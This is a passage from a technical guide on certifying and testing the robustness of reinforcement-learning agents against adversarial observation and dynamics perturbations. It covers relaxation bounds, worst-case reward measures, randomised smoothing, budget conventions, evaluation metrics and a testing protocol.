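Suppose a network takes the input s = (0.6, 0.4) and has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(s₁ + s₂) and h₂ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂). The Q-value of "right" exceeds that of "left" by m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, which is 0.3 at the true state. With a budget of 0.1, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The interval lower bound on m is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the action.

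That bound is too pessimistic because h₁ is lowest when s₁ is low and h₂ is highest when s₁ is high, which can't both happen at once. A linear relaxation accounts for this by bounding each unit with a linear function of the readings. Neither unit's input can fall below zero here, so both units are exactly linear and m equals 2s₂ − 0.5. Its minimum is 0.1, so the action is safe. If a unit's input can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the relaxation adds some error because it replaces the ReLU with a region that contains it, whose upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

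| Budget | Interval bound on m | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

At 0.14 no perturbation can change the action, yet neither method certifies it. A failed certificate therefore does not show that an attack exists. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between certificates and attack results on Pong. Two versions of SA-DQN both kept the maximum score of 21 under a gradient attack with a budget of 1/255. The action certification rate, the share of decisions that provably no perturbation within the budget can change, was 100 per cent for the version whose training penalty used convex relaxation and zero for the version whose penalty used a gradient search. Relaxations are often tight only for networks trained to make them tight.

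For continuous actions, almost any perturbation changes the torque a little, so the relaxation can only limit the size of the change.

### Why certified actions rarely give a certified return

If every action in an episode is certified, the adversary can't change any of them, so the return is certified too. SA-DQN achieved this in all 50 test episodes of Pong. Fifty successes in 50 independent episodes imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 94 per cent of episodes are fully certified wins. Since no score is below −21, the expected worst-case score is then between about 18.6 and the maximum of 21. The next episode could still contain uncertified frames, and Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" because such training provides no certificates on unseen data.

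Certificates for individual actions no longer guarantee a lower bound on return once a few actions are uncertified. If 99 per cent of the decisions in a 1,000-decision episode are certified, an adversary might still change the other 10. Changing one of them early can send the agent into states that the test never visited, where none of the certificates apply.

A tester could instead try to bound every state that the agent might reach, but simple bounds can be very loose. The car that steers back by its reported offset never strays more than 0.1 from the centre when the reports are wrong by up to 0.1. With interval bounds, if the position lies within w of the centre, the correction lies within w + 0.1, and adding the two intervals puts the next position within 2w + 0.1. Starting from the centre, the bound after ten steps is 102.3, about a thousand times the true limit. A relaxation that tracks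 how the correction depends on the position would avoid this error for a linear car. For a walking robot, it would also need bounds on the simulator's contacts and on the reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying the reward is infeasible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

### Absolute and Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two measures for tasks with discrete actions. Both use the output bounds to list the actions an adversary might be able to trigger at each step. An action is listed if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound among all actions.

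The Absolute Worst-Case Reward is the lowest total reward over all possible sequences of listed actions. The list contains every action that a perturbation can trigger, and perhaps others, so the result is a lower bound on the worst-case return. This holds only if the policy and the environment are deterministic, because otherwise a bad action may happen to turn out well during the search. The search also takes a prohibitive amount of computation, since an episode with two listed actions at each of 40 steps already has about a trillion sequences.

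The Greedy Worst-Case Reward follows a single sequence. At each step it takes the listed action with the lowest Q-value, or with the lowest probability if the agent has a policy network, and continues from the resulting state. The cost grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. The result can be wrong in two directions:

- **Too high.** The action with the lowest Q-value may not begin the worst sequence. In the delivery example, the greedy choice is the pause, so the measure misses the cliff path.
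- **Too low.** Some listed actions may be impossible to trigger, like "left" in the two-unit network at a budget of 0.14.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on the first 80 frames of Freeway, checking only whether the agent was guaranteed to score its first point. The measures agreed in every episode at three of five budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too high in the remaining 3. The result is encouraging, but the test was short and had a yes-or-no outcome, so errors could be larger over a full game.

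The table gives results for full games with a budget of 1/255.

| Game and agent | Return under ten-step PGD | Certified actions | Greedy Worst-Case Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,237 | 97.6% | 1,197 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,350 | 98.1% | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 44,300 | 60.2% | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 44,445 | 99.4% | 45,770 |

RADIAL's greedy score on RoadRunner is higher than its score under attack. The difference is within the noise, but a lower bound on the worst case could not reliably exceed the score under an attack. SA-DQN's result on the same game means either that PGD failed to find an attack that severely lowers this agent's score, or that the relaxation included harmful actions that no perturbation can trigger. A tester can check by running PGD with the greedy measure's chosen action as its target at each step.

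### The total-variation bound

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on the loss of value needs no simulation of the attack at all, only a limit on how much perturbations can change the policy's action probabilities. Andam and colleagues traced the error in its constant to a missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of the proof's two terms. They also replaced the maximum over all states with an average over the states that the unattacked policy visits. The corrected bound is

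nominal return − worst-case return ≤ [2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²] · E[D(s)],

where D(s) is the largest total variation that any allowed perturbation causes in state s.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000. If perturbations change the policy by 0.01 in total variation, the bound on the loss is 200. But every return lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200 under any perturbation. In general, the bound is tighter than this trivial limit only if the average change is below 1 − γ.

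A better proof could not tighten this bound much. For example, an agent on a tightrope might earn 1 at every step until its first wrong action and −1 at every step from then on. Without an attack, it never errs and earns 100. If the adversary can raise the probability of a wrong action to 0.01 at each step, the expected return falls to about −0.5. This loss of about 100.5 is half of what the theorem allows. A much tighter bound would have to use information about the task, such as how often the agent can recover from a mistake.

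For a deterministic policy, D(s) is 0 in states where the action is certified, and elsewhere the only bound on it is 1. Its average is therefore at most the share of uncertified actions. Zhang and colleagues certified 98.4 per cent of SA-DQN's actions on BankHeist. With γ = 0.99 and rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the remaining 1.6 per cent still permits a loss of about 320, which is more than the whole range of possible returns.

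Gaussian policies face a similarly strict condition. Shifting the mean of one torque by d changes the policy by about 0.4d/σ in total variation, where σ is the policy's standard deviation. (Zhang and colleagues' formula gives twice this because it omits a factor of one half.) To keep this change below 0.01, the tester must show that no perturbation moves the mean by more than about σ/40. This requires a relaxation, because a gradient search may miss the largest shift and so can't guarantee the bound.

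### Smoothing certificates for whole episodes

Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, gives a guarantee for a whole episode without bounding the network or the simulator. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. The adversary perturbs the observations first and can't see the noise in advance. If its perturbations are small compared with the noise, the noisy observations have nearly the same distribution with and without the attack, so the results of the episode must be similar.

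To make this exact, let B limit the Euclidean size of all the perturbations in the episode taken together, the square root of the sum of their squares. Let p be the probability that the smoothed agent earns at least some target return without an attack. Under attack, this probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The adversary may know the true state and adapt to everything that has happened so far, as long as it keeps to the total.

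Suppose the smoothed agent earns at least 1,000 in 95 per cent of episodes without an attack, and B equals σ. Under attack, it still earns at least 1,000 in at least 74 per cent of episodes. If returns are never negative, its worst-case expected return is therefore at least 740. The tester has to estimate p from a sample, which weakens the guarantee. With 950 successes in 1,000 episodes, the 99 per cent lower confidence bound on p is about 0.93, and the guarantee falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

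Most published tests renew the adversary's budget at every step. An adversary that may change each of n readings by ε at each of T steps has a total budget of B = ε√(nT). For Walker2d, with 17 readings, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.05, B is about 6.5. Keeping B/σ at 1 would need noise about 6.5 times the normal spread of the readings, which hardly any policy could walk with. Whole-episode smoothing therefore suits short episodes, or an adversary that can interfere only a few times.

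Smoothing can also certify single decisions against an adversary with a Euclidean limit ε at each step. Scale the Q-values to between 0 and 1 and average them over many noisy copies of the observation. The action with average Qₐ then stays ahead of one with average Q_b if

Φ⁻¹(Qₐ) − Φ⁻¹(Q_b) > 2ε/σ.

For averages of 0.8 and 0.5, this holds for any ε below 0.42σ. The method only runs the network, so quantisers and other awkward components don't matter. But these certificates again cover only one step, and using them to bound the return requires a search like the one used for the Absolute Worst-Case Reward.

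All these guarantees apply to the agent with the noise added. Removing the noise to recover nominal return also removes the guarantee.

### Exact answers in small tabular problems

With finitely many states, a tester can skip the bounds and compute the worst case. For a fixed policy π that reacts only to the current observation, the worst-case value V_w satisfies the Bellman equation for the optimal adversary:

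V_w(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV_w(s′)],

with the inner sum over s′. To solve it, Zhang and colleagues set V to zero everywhere and sweep through the states. In each state they try every allowed false observation, keep the lowest result as the new V(s), and repeat until the values settle. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ.

In the three-state example, a softened version of the best ordinary policy picks the right action with probability 0.9. Without an attack it earns 0.9 per step, or 90 in total. The adversary can always show a state that calls for the other action, which reduces the reward to 0.1 per step. The sweeps give 0.1, then 0.199, then 0.297, and approach 10. The value is only 6.3 after 100 sweeps and 9.93 after 500, so stopping too early gives too low a value. If the last sweep changed no value by more than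 Δ, the remaining error is at most Δγ/(1 − γ), or 99Δ here. When rewards are never negative, every intermediate value is a certified lower bound.

The tester can now grade each attack by the share of the possible loss it causes. If all starting states are equally likely, an adversary that shows one of the three states at random reduces this policy's return to 54.4, a loss of 35.6 out of a possible 80 points, or 44 per cent. An attack guided by a perfect critic of the unattacked policy reduces the return to 10, which is 100 per cent of the possible loss.

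An attack can score perfectly on this problem without planning, because the most harmful immediate action is also the adversary's best long-term choice. In the delivery example, the same attack causes only 3 of the possible 90 points of loss. A calibration set needs at least one problem like the delivery example.

Exact solutions are also possible for changed dynamics if the set of possible dynamics is rectangular. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding the best robust policy for an unrestricted set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Hafsi and colleagues compared their policy gradient with exact solutions and found that carrying the full derivative back through the episode mattered for the policy's accuracy, which would have been hard to detect without a known answer.

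Tables don't scale to the usual benchmarks. Dividing each of Hopper's 11 readings into ten levels would produce 100 billion states.

### Linear-quadratic control with a Wasserstein penalty

Linear-quadratic control provides exact answers for continuous states. The next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Hafsi and colleagues cite work by Yang, and by Kim and Yang, that solves this case with a Wasserstein penalty. The solution uses a Riccati equation, which is a recursion for the coefficients of the quadratic cost.

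Suppose a car halves its offset at every step, so x becomes 0.5x, and pays a cost of x² per step. An adversary may move the next position from 0.5x to y, but pays λ(y − 0.5x)². This is the penalised problem inside the Wasserstein dual formula, except that the adversary now raises a cost. If the future cost from y is Py², the adversary maximises

Py² − λ(y − 0.5x)².

For λ > P, the maximum is at y = 0.5x · λ/(λ − P), and substituting it gives the Riccati equation

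P = 1 + 0.25 · λP/(λ − P).

With λ = 6 and P = 0 after the last step, working backwards gives P = 1, 1.3, 1.41 and 1.46, approaching 1.5 for long episodes. At P = 1.5, the exact adversary moves the car to two-thirds of its previous offset at each step, instead of half. The table shows a long episode that starts at x = 1.

| Adversary | Next offset | Total cost | Cost minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
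| None | 0.500x | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Guided by the unattacked cost | 0.643x | 1.704 | 1.496 |
| Exact | 0.667x | 1.800 | 1.500 |

The middle row is the continuous version of a critic-guided attack. It undervalues the later steps because it uses P = 1.333, the coefficient without an adversary. Testers should grade attacks on the last column, because an attack could raise the total cost by ignoring the penalty. If the penalty weight λ is below 4, the adversary's gain can grow without limit over long episodes, so an implementation that reports a finite answer has a bug or stopped too early.

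The solution also gives a bound for a fixed budget: the exact adversary's squared shifts add up to 0.05, and no other adversary with that total can cause a cost above 1.8. Because the budget covers the whole episode, this bound doesn't test a claim about shifts limited to a fixed radius at every step. A fixed radius would add terms in |x| to the future cost, and the recursion for a single coefficient would no longer work.

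Linear-quadratic problems are easy for gradient methods because each search has a single smooth maximum when the attack penalty is above its critical value. They can expose a wrong sign, a misplaced factor of 2 or an attack that doesn't look ahead, but not an attack that misses rare jumps. The cliff example, whose exact worst case is also known, can be used to test for that failure.

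## Budgets, metrics and reporting

Even with a strong attack, a tester has to decide how large the perturbations may be, how to turn hundreds of episode returns into one number, and how many trained agents to attack. Each choice can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### Raw, normalised and pixel units

In raw units, an ε of 0.05 lets the adversary change every reading by up to 0.05, whether it is measured in radians or metres per second. MuJoCo tests usually apply ε to normalised observations instead. The software subtracts each reading's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ, so the adversary may change the raw reading by up to εσ. Suppose a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its velocity has one of 4 radians per second. A normalised budget of 0.05 then allows errors of up to 0.01 radians and 0.2 radians per second. A raw budget of 0.05 would allow five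 times as much error in the angle but only a quarter as much in the velocity.

The standard deviations used to normalise observations depend on the policy that produced the data. If each agent uses its own, a cautious walking agent whose joint velocities have half the usual spread will have its velocity perturbations limited to half the usual size at the same ε. Part of its apparent robustness then comes from the smaller perturbation set. Using the same standard deviations for every agent avoids this. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions, with standard deviations taken from the undefended agent's attack-free episodes.

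For images, ε is usually a number of brightness levels out of 255. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, uses 8/255 for CarRacing, a driving task with image observations. That is 8 levels for raw pixels, or about 0.031 for pixels scaled to between 0 and 1. If a tester enters 0.031 in software that expects raw pixels, the attack can change each pixel by only 0.031 of a level, so almost any policy will look robust.

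The most defensible budget is based on the errors the tester expects in use. If the angle sensor in the example is accurate to 0.01 radians, its normalised budget is 0.05. The velocity sensor's budget might be 0.02 or 0.2, so a realistic test may set a separate limit for each reading. For changes to the dynamics, the tester can copy states into a simulator with, say, 20 per cent more mass and measure how much the next state changes. The time between decisions also matters, because an adversary that shifts the state at every decision does so twice as often at 100 decisions a second as at 50.

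### The customary MuJoCo values

Tests of observation attacks usually set ε to 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d, in normalised units. On Walker2d, the adversary may therefore shift each reading by up to 5 per cent of its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues used the Hopper and Walker2d values in 2020, and their 2021 paper used 0.15 for HalfCheetah. They don't appear to have derived these values from the accuracy of any sensor. Later work kept them, and Andam and colleagues say the reason is comparability with earlier evaluations.

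The original values may have been chosen because they were large enough to harm undefended agents. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues also used 0.2 for Ant, 0.3 for an inverted pendulum and 1.5 for Reacher, a robot-arm task. The strongest attack reduced the undefended DDPG agent's return from 1,487 to 142 on Ant, from 1,000 to 92 on the pendulum, and from −4.4 to −27.9 on Reacher. These drops are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it.

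The conventional budget for Ant also changed, from 0.2 in the 2020 paper to 0.15 in the 2021 paper, so the two papers' attacked returns on Ant aren't directly comparable. One table in the 2020 appendix gives Hopper's budget as 0.05, but its Robust Sarsa returns are identical to those listed elsewhere for 0.075, so the 0.05 is probably a misprint.

A policy trained at a budget of 0.05 might resist attacks of that size but fail at 0.06, and a score at one budget can't show this. Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore attacked their agents at several budgets. At every budget, SA-PPO's lowest return under attack was higher than ordinary PPO's.

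### Measures that rank policies differently

Suppose a tester runs two policies for 100 episodes under each condition. Without an attack, policy A earns 5,000 and policy B earns 3,200. At half the full budget, their lowest average returns are 4,800 and 3,100. At the full budget, the stronger of two attacks makes A earn 4,000 in 80 episodes and nothing in the other 20, while B earns 3,000 in every episode. Under the weaker attack, they average 4,500 and 3,100.

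| Measure | How to compute it | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked return | Mean return under one attack, here the weaker | 4,500 | 3,100 | A |
| Minimum across attacks | Lowest mean under any attack tried | 3,200 | 3,000 | A |
| Drop from nominal | Nominal return minus that minimum | 1,800 | 200 | B |
| Area under the curve | Average height of the curve of return against ε | 4,450 | 3,100 | A |
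| Normalised area | The same, divided by nominal return | 0.89 | 0.97 | B |
| Conditional value at risk at 20% | Mean of the worst 20 per cent of episodes | 0 | 3,000 | B |
| Interquartile mean | Mean of the middle 50 per cent of episodes | 4,000 | 3,000 | A |

The last two rows use the stronger attack. A is better for someone who cares about average reward, while B is better if a single failed episode would wreck the robot.

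The minimum return across attacks is the right summary for a claim about worst-case return, because it is the tightest upper bound the attacks provide. An average can hide a failure if some of the attacks are weak. On Walker2d, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports a robust PPO agent with a nominal return of 4,323. Six attacks leave it with at least 3,967, but two others reduce it to 293 and 281. The agent's average return over all eight attacks is about 3,190, but its worst-case return is at most about 281.

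Measuring robustness by the drop from nominal return favours agents whose nominal return is low, such as ARPO on Ant. Percentage drops are also hard to interpret when returns are negative. On Reacher, the fall from −4.4 to −27.9 would be a loss of more than 500 per cent.

The area under the curve covers several budgets, but the weight of each depends on their spacing. Mohan and colleagues tested at 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. If straight lines join the points, the return at 0.025 gets 40 per cent of the weight and the nominal return only 5 per cent. Dividing by the nominal return makes tasks with different reward scales comparable, but produces extreme scores when that return is close to zero. An agent that earns 10 without an attack and −164 at every budget with a defence in place would score −16.4, the same as Mohan and colleagues' weak LunarLander PPO agent with outlier clipping.

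Conditional value at risk should be reported with the fraction of worst episodes it averages, and it needs enough episodes. At 5 per cent, a test of 50 episodes would base the score on only the worst two or three. An attacker trained to lower the average return may not cause the most disastrous episodes, so a claim about the worst 5 per cent needs an attacker trained on that measure.

The interquartile mean limits the influence of a few extreme results, but it can hide failures, such as policy A's, that occur in up to a quarter of the episodes. A tester should therefore report it only alongside the ordinary mean.

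### Training runs, attackers and episodes

A measured return varies with the random seed of the victim's training, the attackers' seeds and settings, and the test episodes. A badly trained attacker can only loosen the upper bound on an agent's worst-case return, so the tester should keep the strongest attacker for each agent instead of averaging over all attackers. To judge a training method, however, the tester needs the whole distribution of results over the victim's training runs.

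Many episodes of one agent measure that agent precisely but say little about the method that produced it. Suppose agents trained by the same method differ in their average attacked return with a standard deviation of σ_train, and a single agent's episodes vary with a standard deviation of σ_episode. If the tester trains K agents and runs n episodes of each, the standard error of the method's average is

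√(σ_train²/K + σ_episode²/(Kn)).

With σ_train = 800 and σ_episode = 1,000, testing one agent for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of about 801. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each uses the same number of episodes but gives a standard error of about 255. Testing the single agent for a million episodes would only reduce its standard error to 800.

The word "seed" can refer to a training run or to a set of test episodes. Mohan and colleagues used three seeds for each configuration, and Andam and colleagues ran each attack with 20 seeds of 50 episodes. Both used the seeds for test episodes of one trained agent, so their results don't show how a second training run would turn out.

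In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times per task, attacked every agent and plotted the medians and quartiles. For DDPG, they trained 11 agents per method and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. Using the median prevents a lucky run from representing the method, but up to five of the 11 agents could have failed completely without changing the median. Even if ten out of ten agents pass a test, the method's true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

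Repeating a large attack search for every training run would take about 13,800 CPU-hours per task for ten agents, at the rate of Andam and colleagues. Running a moderate search on all ten, and the full search only on the two or three that look most and least robust, would take less compute.

### Choosing the agent with the test attacks

If the tester attacks several agents and reports the one that resisted best, part of its score is luck. Suppose five agents would each average 3,300 over repeated attack searches, but the results of single searches have a standard deviation of 300 because some attackers train badly. The best of the five results will average about 3,650, but a new search on the chosen agent would average about 3,300. A method with more settings to tune also has more chances of a lucky result.

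Andam and colleagues ran the full evaluation on every candidate that passed the preliminary round, and reported the one that performed best under attack. Their test of RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, which compares three values of the permitted loss on three tasks, shows the effect of this selection. For both methods on all three tasks, the agent in the main results has the value that did best under Robust Sarsa.

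Each agent faced 2,328 attackers, so luck in training any one attacker probably adds little to these scores. But the selected agents may perform better against the three attack families than against a fourth. The RaC methods also had more chances to find a good agent, because their search over settings was about twice as large as SA-Reg's, even before counting the permitted loss.

Held-out attackers serve the same purpose as a test set in supervised learning. The tester uses development attackers to tune the methods and choose the agents, freezes the agents, and only then trains a second group of attackers. Using new seeds for the same attacks corrects for luck, but the second group must also include an attack family not used in development to test whether the agent resists only familiar attacks. If the tester changes the agent after seeing the results, the next evaluation needs a new group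 of attackers.

The lowest return under any development or held-out attack is a valid upper bound on the chosen agent's worst-case return. A comparison of methods should use the same held-out search and the same number of candidate agents for each method.

### A protocol for a Wasserstein claim

Suppose a paper claims that its Hopper agents keep an expected return of at least 2,000 under any dynamics in a rectangular order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05. The ball surrounds each next state, the ground distance is Euclidean, and the states are in normalised units. A tester could proceed as follows:

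1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the normalising factors, the distribution of starting states, the episode length and whether the return is discounted. Choose all attack budgets before seeing any results.
2. **Train the comparison policies.** Train ten agents with the Wasserstein method, ten without a defence, ten with domain randomisation and ten against next-state shifts in the norm ball of the same radius. Give every method equal simulation and tuning, and use only development attackers for choices. Measure each agent's nominal return over 100 episodes.
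3. **Run a gradient search.** For each frozen agent, train a critic and use its gradient to find a harmful shift of at most 0.05 in the next state. Apply the shift in the simulator. If the simulator corrects an impossible state, such as a foot below the floor, measure the distance to the state it actually enters.
4. **Check the search.** On saved states, compare one gradient step with several, double the number of steps, and try many random shifts of the same size.
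5. **Train an adversary with the same transport budget.** Its network sees the state, the action and the reference next state, and outputs a direction and a distance m. The simulator makes that shift with probability min(1, (0.05/m)²) and otherwise leaves the next state alone. A shift of 0.5 thus happens 1 per cent of the time. The expected squared distance never exceeds 0.05², so every such adversary is inside the ball. Train it in the same way as SA-RL, without gradients from the agent.
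6. **Sweep the physical parameters.** Vary mass and friction, and record how far each altered simulator moves the next state from the reference at the state-action pairs the agent visits.
7. **Calibrate the attacks.** Run the same attack code on a 100-step task in which the agent falls only if a shift reaches a distance of 1. With a radius of 0.1, the exact adversary leaves the agent standing in 37 per cent of episodes. An adversary that leaves it standing in 60 per cent has caused 40 of the 63 possible percentage points of damage. The gradient search should cause none, because it can't make a shift that large. Add a linear-quadratic problem to catch errors in signs and constants.
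8. **Measure the strongest attack again.** Run 100 fresh episodes of each agent against its strongest attacker, because the lowest of many averages is partly luck. If the new mean is 1,500 with a standard deviation of 1,200, the standard error is 120 and the 95 per cent interval ends at about 1,735, well below the claimed 2,000.

The tester should publish each agent's nominal return, its mean and worst-20-per-cent return under every attack, and the settings of all the attackers. The possible results then support different conclusions:

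| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A valid attack lowers an agent's expected return clearly below 2,000 | The claim is false for that agent |
| The gradient search fails but the trained adversary succeeds | The claim is false, and the gradient search missed large jumps or damage that needs planning |
| Every attack fails, including on the calibration task | The attacks are too weak to test the claim |
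| Every attack fails on Hopper, but the trained adversary comes close to the exact answer in calibration | The claim has survived a serious test, but nobody has proved it |
| The return is low only in simulators that move the next state by more than 0.05 | The agent has a weakness outside the ball, unless mixing in the reference dynamics brings the attack within budget |
| Domain randomisation does equally well under all the attacks | The test has found no benefit from Wasserstein training over random variation |
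| Nine agents keep at least 2,000 and one falls to 300 | The method can produce agents that resist these attacks, but doesn't do so reliably |
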